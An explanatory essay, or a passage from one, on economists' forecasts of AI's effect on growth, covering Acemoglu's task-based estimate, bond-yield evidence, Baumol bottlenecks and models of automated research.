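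Chevalier suggested that countries may be relying on one another to pay for preventing extinction. A country that prevents it bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. AI makes this harder, because a country that held back its own companies might let foreign companies overtake them. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which may prefer to keep racing if it believes its rivals will race anyway. His ideas for changing this include international agreements and a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

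### The Dallas Fed's chart and the IMF's exercise

Official institutions also began to discuss these scenarios. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a short article by Wynne and Derr. It charted American GDP per person from 1870 and continued the line along four possible paths to 2050. One followed the historical trend of about 1.9% a year, and another added 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth for a decade. A third rose almost vertically as machines learned to produce everything, and the fourth fell to zero because humanity went extinct.

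The chart spread widely. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* summarised its scenarios as "human extinction, infinite wealth or 0.3% faster productivity growth".

Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. They thought the 0.3-point gain more reasonable, though it was the lowest figure in a Goldman Sachs range with a median of 1.5 points. A 0.3-point gain would leave Americans only a few thousand dollars a year better off in 2050. The article carried the usual disclaimer that the views were theirs and not the Federal Reserve's. The chart therefore shows that staff at a central bank thought the extreme scenarios worth mentioning, but it is very weak evidence of whether they expected them.

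The IMF went further in December 2025, when it held a workshop with EconTAI in which officials had to plan for such a future. The first day had talks by AI experts and economists, including Ben Jones, Halperin and Susan Athey. On the second day, a smaller group met in private for an exercise designed with the Windfall Trust. According to the IMF's *Scenario Planning Workshop on the Global Economic and Financial Implications* (2025), participants had to assume that AI could do many cognitive and manual tasks, then consider how it might spread over five years and what that would mean for economic policy and the financial system.

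The exercise used much the same method as the Stanford workshop, but the participants came from an institution that might one day have to lend to a country whose tax revenue had collapsed. The Windfall Trust followed this in 2026 with a workshop in Washington for more than 40 economists, technologists and policy specialists, according to its *Brief #13*.

Korinek also presented on the subject at the Bank of England in 2026. He explained in his slides why AI could raise or lower the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy. Heavy borrowing by companies to build data centres pushes the rate up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes it down. A central bank that expected only the investment boom might set rates too high just as households were cutting their spending.

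## Why do many economists still expect modest gains?

Economists can plan for an economy transformed by AI without expecting one, and many still forecast a fairly ordinary decade. Their forecasts vary widely. In the best-known low estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Others think growth could reach 4–5% a year, about double the recent American rate but modest compared with predictions of 15% or 30%.

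### Adding up the savings task by task

The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, starts from a task-based model and applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how small improvements add up:

productivity gain = share of GDP from the tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks.

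Suppose checking invoices accounts for 1% of GDP and new software makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so productivity rises by about 0.2%.

Acemoglu assumed that tasks exposed to AI make up about 20% of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of them within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of GDP. To estimate the savings in labour costs, he averaged a 40% gain among skilled professionals using ChatGPT and a 14% gain at a customer-service firm, which gives 27%. Labour is about half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, about as much as American output per hour normally rises in four months.

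Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The table uses the inputs as given in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | Aghion and Bunel use a study of the abilities that jobs require |
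| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | They let computing costs fall by 22% a year |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | They add a study of programmers and use a later, higher figure for customer service |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | Aghion and Bunel made no new estimate and give 57% as Acemoglu's own value |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

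Acemoglu's second input, 23%, is the hardest to defend. It comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that keeping it fixed for a decade assumes AI won't get any cheaper. Correcting that assumption alone roughly doubles his estimate, to 1.4%.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the 60% figure, which also has problems. The study behind it measured shares of tasks, not of GDP, and AI may have abilities that a job requires and still be unable to do the job. Aghion and Bunel's own range is 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's figure at the low end.

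The formula can also produce large estimates. Korinek and colleagues used a similar one for their 2026 scenarios and got a six-year productivity gain of 0.7% in the modest scenario and 13.4% in the extreme one.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights each task by its present share of GDP, so a task that nobody does yet gets zero weight. An economist who had applied it to the early internet would have counted cheaper letters and catalogues but not search engines. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter a lot. In an interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that large gains would require AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He doubts that the industry is trying to build such AI.

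The modest estimates also leave out AI's effect on research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb, which raised productivity only while it was spreading, from technologies whose effects last longer because they lead to further inventions. Acemoglu's formula treats AI as the first kind. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for dismissing AI's effect on research in a single sentence, and argues that making research more dependent on computing could by itself double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, but they say so in their abstract and describe their estimate as a possible lower bound. They also warn that a few dominant technology companies could keep out innovative rivals and limit the gains.

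The formula is also unsuited to much stronger AI, because it is accurate only for small changes. If AI did every task in the economy without any labour cost, the formula would give a productivity gain of 57% in ten years, or about 4.6% a year, because labour's share is 57%. In the growth models, where machines build more machines, full automation can raise growth far more. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best read as a forecast that assumes AI remains roughly as useful as the tools researchers tested in 2022 and 2023.

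AI has improved a lot since then, but Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. The paper's lower estimate, which allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, is roughly the same. He repeated the 5% figure in a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. There he argued that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs.

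Acemoglu's concerns about AI have changed more than his estimates. By July, recent advances had made him more concerned about near-term disruption (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*), and he signed the laureates' statement. In October he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" (posts collected in Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). But he suspects that the companies are building a "distorted intelligence" that malfunctions more often as people demand more of it. That is a reason to doubt that firms will hand over many more tasks, but he hasn't used it to produce a new estimate.

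### Electricity, computers and slow adoption

A technology can be very capable for decades before it changes measured productivity. Aghion and Bunel give the example of electricity. In a nineteenth-century factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine, so owners had to line up similar machines beside it. The first factories to electrify kept this layout. From the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, small motors let each machine run independently, so owners could arrange them into assembly lines.

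Acemoglu's essay gives a more recent example, the speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. It was already about 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing out of it for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and incompatible software.

Early investment in AI can make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose an insurer's 100 employees handle 100,000 claims a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI. The other 90 handle 90,000 claims, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When they finish, the same 100 people handle 130,000 claims a year. Productivity now looks better than it is, because the statistics don't count the new procedures as an investment. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

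US data fit the early part of the J-curve. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. But the same data would fit a technology that never achieves much, so the J-curve gives no reason to expect large gains, although it explains why their absence in 2026 doesn't rule them out later.

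The historical comparison doesn't give a firm date either. Aghion and Bunel start the thirty years with the machine learning of the 1990s and expect gains about now. Starting with ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. The comparison is more informative about the size of the gains. AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if it matched electricity's effect in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched the effect of computers in the United States around 2000. On this view, even a great invention raises annual growth by only about one point, and only until everyone has adopted it.

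The main reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI system can rewrite a firm's old software, move its records and train its staff, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. AI also reaches people through phones and computers they already own. In March 2024, a senior Federal Reserve official suggested that generative AI might change workplaces faster than earlier technologies, according to Axios' *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies* (2024). The San Francisco Fed (2026) credits the humanlike interface of chatbots with getting people and firms to try them.

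So far, the evidence supports this reply for the first use of AI, but much less for reorganising work around it. An AI could plan a new way of running a hospital in minutes, but the managers would still have to persuade doctors, insurers and regulators. Slow adoption matters less if the technology keeps improving quickly, as in Tom Cunningham's example of an AI workforce that doubles every year.

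Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that capabilities are exploding and cite AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, they argue, needs five things to happen together:

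- firms automate quickly across the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on whatever firms have automated
- there are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The list is a useful corrective to forecasts that consider only capabilities, but the last item isn't strictly necessary. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy whose machines produce two thirds of their own value each year, growth was almost 12% without any automated research. The items also aren't independent, because automated research would make rapid automation of everything else more likely.

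Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their forecast, because they would win it even if growth reached 12%.

### Have investors priced in transformative AI?

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices offer a different kind of evidence. The test that Halperin and his co-authors popularised adds impatience (p) to expected growth in consumption (g), weighted by how fast extra consumption loses its value (c):

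r = p + g × c.

If p is 1% and c is 2, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate (r) of 5%, growth of 10% implies 21%, and growth of 30% implies 61%.

Long-term rates were far below the higher figures when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their post in January 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. Later that year, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they tested whether real rates and growth are connected. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show the real rate directly, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher too. Survey data on inflation expectations from 89 countries gave similar results.

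These are the best data available, but the link is less secure than it looks. The American series starts in 1999, so it covers only about two separate ten-year periods, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their data points overlap. None of the four countries came close to 10% growth. The formula is also a better guide to the direction of rates than to their level. It implies a real rate of 5% when growth is 2%, but in ordinary times real rates on safe bonds have usually been well below that.

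Low rates are also compatible with a substantial chance of transformation. If investors saw a 10% chance that money would be worthless to them within 20 years, because everyone would be either extremely rich or dead, they would pay about 10% less today for a bond that returns $100 in 20 years. That discount raises the annual interest rate by only about half a percentage point, which is easy to miss among the effects of government borrowing, ageing populations and central-bank policy. A 50% chance would add about 3.5 points, which would be much harder to miss. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but only weak evidence about whether they think it possible.

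Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods can make it more valuable. For example, a person who expected a $200,000 treatment that added twenty healthy years of life would want to save for it. Investors may also be slow to correct a mistake. A trader who is sure that rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors come to agree while the money is still worth having.

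### Bond yields after AI releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. The first version of their paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, released in 2025, examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) puts the typical fall at more than ten basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point.

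Under the simple formula, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes were less likely. With c at 2, a fall of ten basis points corresponds to expected growth falling only from 2% to 1.95% a year.

The updated paper makes that reading less plausible. It covers 30 releases by four companies from November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) now find that yields fell mostly after releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. They suggest that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously after all.

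Good news about AI can lower yields if it makes the future more uncertain, because people then save more as a precaution. The usual way to include this is to subtract a term from the formula:

r = p + g × c − ½ × c² × σ²,

where σ is the uncertainty about growth, measured as a standard deviation. With c at 2, the extra term is less than 0.1 percentage points when σ is 2%, but 2 points when σ is 10%. A release that raised expected growth from 2% to 3% and σ from 2% to 10% would leave rates almost unchanged.

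*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, likewise argues that falling yields needn't mean lower growth expectations. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* similarly expects AI to lower real rates in the medium term through precautionary saving and better government finances, even if it raises growth later. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, gains when yields fall.

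*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term yields move one way after the release of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the other way after the release of closed models, which their owners control. A sample of mostly closed models could therefore misrepresent the total effect of AI progress.

If uncertainty moves yields, the original test is much weaker, because investors who take transformative AI seriously might still accept low rates. As of 2026, the bond market is poor evidence for either side of the debate.

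### Does training in economics create a blind spot?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that economists are cautious because their education makes them worse at thinking about AGI, by which he means AI that could found companies, do research and learn new jobs on its own. Economics students learn to divide inputs into labour, meaning people, and capital, meaning tools. Because AGI isn't human, he says, economists class it as capital and expect it to behave like an injection-moulding machine, when it would have more in common with a fast-growing population. He also objects that economists assume markets will settle into equilibrium, treat GDP as a measure of how much the world is changing, and forget that a powerful AI might take resources instead of trading for them.

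Byrnes criticises Acemoglu for assuming, without discussion, that no new technique will go far beyond today's language models within ten years. The complaint is fair, because the assumption determines the result and someone who read only the formula would not notice it.

The charge doesn't fit growth theorists nearly as well. Nordhaus, and Aghion and colleagues, both put machines that fully replace workers into standard equations and found accelerating growth. Moll and Imas get the same result from the kind of model they teach undergraduates, and write that nothing in growth theory keeps growth below 10%. They reject double-digit growth in the near future, but they give their reasons, so they have clearly considered the possibility.

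Byrnes is also wrong that a market for AGI could have no equilibrium. In the growth models, such a market can clear at every date while the quantity of AI keeps growing. Economists such as Trammell agree with him about GDP. His point about force is harder to answer, because most growth models assume that people keep what they own.

Surveys show a gap between AI researchers' and economists' expectations, but not its cause. In one survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, although the answers depended on how the question was worded. Expectations also vary among economists. In a 2023 survey of European economists, 64% chose the option that AI would raise world growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, though many of them commented that the rise would be smaller.

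Comparing economists with people who build AI can't show that economics training is why economists expect modest gains. A better test would be to ask students about AGI before and after their economics courses, or to compare economists with historians and chemists. Byrnes relies instead on published examples and his own conversations with economists. He accepts that other professions make similar mistakes, and says that soldiers tend to see AGI as another weapon, while computer scientists expect it to resemble the language models they already know.

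## Can bottlenecks prevent explosive growth even if AI is very capable?

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding, yet they expect growth of only 4–5% a year. Both can be true if the slow parts of the economy hold back the fast ones. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how this happens: some services get more expensive because other industries become more productive.

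### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's best-known example is a string quartet. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians about as long to play as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more in an hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore get steadily more expensive relative to factory goods, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people keep wanting such services, they spend a growing share of their income on them, and the whole economy's growth gradually slows towards that of the services.

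Ben Jones applied this to AI when he reviewed Davidson's report in 2021. He noted that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But machines like that have made corn cheap, and farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. If farming is 2% of GDP, halving all its costs frees resources worth only 1% of GDP.

His other example was Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The price of a calculation has collapsed, with the number a dollar buys rising by more than 30% a year, but American productivity growth has if anything slowed. People still pay high prices for electricity, travel across town, window repairs and treatment for broken bones.

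Farming fits the theory better than computing does. Nordhaus found that computers' share of consumer spending had risen slightly as they got cheaper. That share is still too small for even very fast improvement in computing to raise total output much.

Jones also doubted that automating every task would be enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but putting more of them on the road doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. A much faster vehicle would help, but someone has to invent it, and invention can be slow even with very capable AI. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories, it would have to wait years for people to build one.

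In his reply to Jones, Davidson accepted that services would become less important as AI made them plentiful. But he expected very large gains first, because first-rate thinking is so scarce today. The potential size of those gains depends on how much of the economy AI leaves untouched and how well its output can replace the rest.

### How high is the ceiling?

Take again an economy with two equally weighted inputs, AI's work (M) and people's work (H), each starting at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI work can at most double total output. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes

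output = (0.5 × √M + 0.5 × √H)².

If AI's work rises a hundredfold, the two terms are 5 and 0.5, so total output rises to 5.5², or about thirtyfold.

The ceiling on output also depends on how much of the economy is hard to automate. If human work has only a tenth of the weight in production and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold.

| Rise in AI's work | Elasticity 0.5, half hard to automate | Elasticity 0.5, a tenth hard to automate | Elasticity 2, half hard to automate |
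|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Hundredfold | 1.98 times | 9.2 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |

The middle column shows Baumol's effect. After a hundredfold rise in AI's work, the tenth of the economy that is hard to automate accounts for 92% of all spending.

Chad Jones has used software to make the same point. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make Americans only about 2% richer. But very capable AI would do far more than today's software. If it could do work that now earns 40% of all income, the same formula would cap output at 67% above today's level.

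Even if bottlenecks set a low limit on output, the economy can grow fast before reaching it. An economy that could become at most ten times richer could grow by 30% a year for eight years, provided AI's work increased about fortyfold in that time. At that rate, an economy that could only double would reach its limit in less than three years. Bottlenecks of this kind are therefore a better argument against a long period of explosive growth than against a short one.

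### Bottlenecks in research

Explosive growth is more plausible if AI can find ways around the bottlenecks, so its effect on research is especially important. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, his chapter for the NBER volume, Ben Jones (2025) starts from Dario Amodei's question about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much does being smarter help, and what gets in the way once intelligence is plentiful?

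In Jones's model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and many tasks to complete, such as proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment and analysing the data. Three things determine how much AI speeds up its work: the share of tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly an unfinished task holds up the others. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, his formula simplifies to

speed of progress = 1 / (a/√C + 1 − a)².

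Here a is the share of tasks that AI does, and C is how many times as much work a dollar buys from AI as from a person on those tasks. If C is 1, AI is no better value than people.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 10 times better value | AI 100 times better value | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times faster | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.6 times | 84 times | 10,000 times |

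The ceiling for a half-automated laboratory is four, rather than two as in the earlier example, because the laboratory can spend its savings on more people for the remaining tasks.

An AI that is ten times as cost-effective as people at 90% of tasks speeds up research more than an infinitely good AI that can do only half the tasks. Agrawal and colleagues likewise write in their introduction to the volume that broad coverage of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence. An AI company that wanted to speed up medicine might therefore achieve more with a mediocre robot technician than with an even more brilliant AI theorist.

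Jones also shows how quickly the returns to intelligence can shrink. In his model, making AI 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times AI's share of the research budget. If AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people, its share is 50% and the gain is 0.5%. When AI is 100 times better value, its share falls to 9%, and another 1% improvement adds only 0.09%. The combine harvester similarly reduced the gains from further improvements in farming.

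The model doesn't predict how many research tasks AI will be able to do, and the number will differ by field. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk at an NBER meeting, Oettl (2026) contrasts drugs and chips, which require physical work to test, with software, where an AI can propose, build and test thousands of versions without any. AI is therefore likely to meet the fewest bottlenecks in software research, which the AI companies are automating first.

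Even if research sped up, the rest of the economy would still have to put the discoveries to use. Research and development makes up only about 3% of the economy. Jones warns of "double bottlenecks", in which slow tasks delay a discovery and other slow tasks then delay its use in production.

### What past automation implies

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much bottlenecks have mattered so far. They use a task-based model of the American economy in which weak links limit total output.

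In their account of automation, a firm replaces a welder with a robot when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because robots improve faster than welders. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a robot that only matched the welder on the day of the switch would be twice as productive as a welder after about 23 years.

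They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023. Machines would have done their 1950 tasks ever more cheaply, but the tasks still done by people would have limited overall growth.

That result helps both sides of the debate. It supports economists who say that very good performance on some tasks adds little by itself. It also means that growth depends mostly on how fast machines take over new tasks, and people who expect explosive growth think AI is about to speed that up.

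The estimates are provisional. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms automate the tasks with above-average labour costs first. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap in productivity growth of 5 points or more, though for a slightly different comparison. In a February talk, they attributed around half of all past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

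In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation speeds itself up because automated research produces ideas that make more automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

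Jones and Tonetti stress that even the second path is slow, because growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. But an economy on that path would have to pass 30% growth before 2060, much sooner than most economists expect. In their model, bottlenecks prevent explosive growth only as long as some essential tasks still need people.

Chad Jones uses computers to illustrate how bottlenecks can limit growth in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the journal version of his essay. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will end 150 years of steady growth at about 2%. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on the essay, stresses the delay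 before any large effect on growth.

Weak links could also make AI dangerous before it makes anyone much richer. In the working-paper version, Chad Jones notes that damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to growth while people still did the other essential tasks, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

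### What the weak-link model leaves out

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) doubts that the Jones–Tonetti model will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. The model includes nothing specific to AI, and an economist could have written down its basic parts ten years ago.

In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. A serious omission is that bottlenecks raise prices, which draws inventors to work on them. If a shortage of electricians tripled their pay, firms would have a strong reason to develop robots that could wire a building. High prices don't guarantee success, though, as decades of costly research into some diseases have shown.

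Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. This would make less difference than it seems to, because digital workers in his version of the equation add to a task's output in the same way as machines do. They therefore relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the scarce work.

Coey also criticises the model for treating ideas about AI like any other ideas, which rules out an AI that improves itself. He concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

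Another critic accepts the framework but expects automation to come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", rises to 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then.

### Can feedback outrun the bottlenecks?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models AI research separately. It divides research into sectors, such as software and hardware, and lets progress in one sector speed up research in the others.

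The connections matter because better software and better chips can together sustain accelerating progress when neither could alone. Suppose that a 10% increase in AI research effort makes AI software 8% more efficient. The same chips can then run 8% more automated researchers, but they improve the software by only 6.4%, so progress fades. Now suppose that the same 10% increase in effort also makes chips 4% better. The software and chip improvements together allow about 12% more research effort, which leads to about 14% more in the next round, so progress accelerates.

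Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

The requirement is more demanding than the 5% figure suggests, because it includes full automation of software research. In Ben Jones's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, automating 99% of tasks leaves a ceiling of 10,000 times, and automating all of them removes the ceiling. The simulation also assumes that recent trends in AI continue.

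Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if machines take over tasks fast enough. To illustrate, suppose that machines are plentiful, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and people spread out over the tasks that still need them. Each time the set of human tasks halves, output can quadruple. The set then has to halve about every 70 years for growth of 2% a year, and about every five years for growth of 30%. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving has to come sooner than the last.

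*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that an intelligence explosion needs. Efficiency determines how many automated researchers a company can run, and capability determines which tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more and more AI researchers, but their progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers stays fixed. In semi-endogenous growth theory, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing at a constant rate, let alone an accelerating one.

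Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that feedback through better software could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The figure is about 65% for better chip designs and about 80% for producing more chips. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, based the article on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, but the percentages are judgments. They also apply only to progress in AI, which could accelerate for years while hospitals and building sites changed slowly.

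### A capabilities explosion without a growth explosion

Moll and Imas accept that growth could in theory explode. They object to the timetable, and say they make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

They suggest choosing a growth rate by first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Being twice as rich implies growth of 4.7% a year, which is close to their baseline. Being ten times as rich implies 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Amodei has spoken of growth of 10–15%, and an Anthropic researcher has advised planning for economic doublings in the 2030s.

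The exercise exposes growth forecasts that nobody has thought through. It is weaker as evidence of what will happen, because people judge a future income against the changes they have already seen.

Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth include continued high spending on automated goods, the condition closest to Baumol's argument. But they expect people to keep buying things that machines can't fully supply. Some jobs are too messy to automate completely, some services are valuable because a person provides them, and some physical inputs are scarce. A family that gets free legal and tax advice from AI may spend the savings on childcare or a house near a good school. Such spending would raise the price of houses near the school but might not increase their number.

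They think people in the AI industry expect too much partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. That is plausible, since software is unusually easy to automate. Byrnes makes almost the reverse complaint about economists, but neither complaint is evidence of how quickly other industries will change.

Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 on growth staying below 15%, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Imas isn't a party to the agreement. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked a total of $60,000 on the opposite side. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of growth reaching 15% is 20%, so they could accept the bet while thinking they would probably lose.

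### The numbers behind the disagreement

| Source | What it assumes | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | AI continues the pattern since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Moll and Imas | AI's capabilities explode, but the economy adapts slowly | 4–5% a year as a baseline for 10–15 years |
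| Davidson and colleagues | Full automation of software research, 5% automation elsewhere | Singularity within six years |

These projections differ less over the elasticity of substitution than one might expect. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4–0.5. GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, uses a value equivalent to about 0.6 between tasks, which is also low enough for tasks to act as bottlenecks. Yet Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that GATE's default settings produce growth of 23% in 2027, and that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

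Epoch AI itself considers the 23% forecast extremely unlikely. It has added optional features to the model that slow growth for other reasons, including that investors are uncertain and that AI developers don't capture all the benefits of their research. A model can therefore include strong bottlenecks and still overstate growth if it leaves out the reasons people hesitate to invest.

The exact value of the elasticity matters a great deal for the ceiling, even when it is below one.

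| Elasticity | Ceiling if half the economy is hard to automate | Ceiling if a tenth is hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times today's output | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |

When bottlenecks limit output only at a very high level, the economy approaches that limit slowly as AI does more work. For example, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.8 and half the economy is hard to automate, a hundredfold rise in AI's work would raise output a little more than fivefold.

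Young's estimate doesn't settle which row is right for the long run. Jones and Tonetti show that when firms can move more tasks from people to machines, the elasticity between capital and labour no longer equals the elasticity between tasks.

The larger disagreement is about how fast the set of tasks that need humans will shrink, and how small it can get. Aghion and colleagues had already shown that full automation can produce explosive growth, but that a few remaining human tasks can keep growth ordinary. The two futures in the Jones–Tonetti paper differ mainly in how fast machines improve and take over tasks. The most striking evidence comes from METR, whose measurements, quoted by Oettl, show that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. This is strong evidence of rapid progress in software, but it doesn't show what share of all paid work AI can do.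 Carollo and colleagues still found only a small effect on national productivity.

The remaining disagreement is about the returns to research. The estimates Trammell and Korinek collected are above one for chips and AI software but well below one for the economy as a whole. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can still explode because fast progress in a few sectors contributes to progress in the others. Economists have little direct evidence on how strong those connections are, since no sector has yet fully automated its research.

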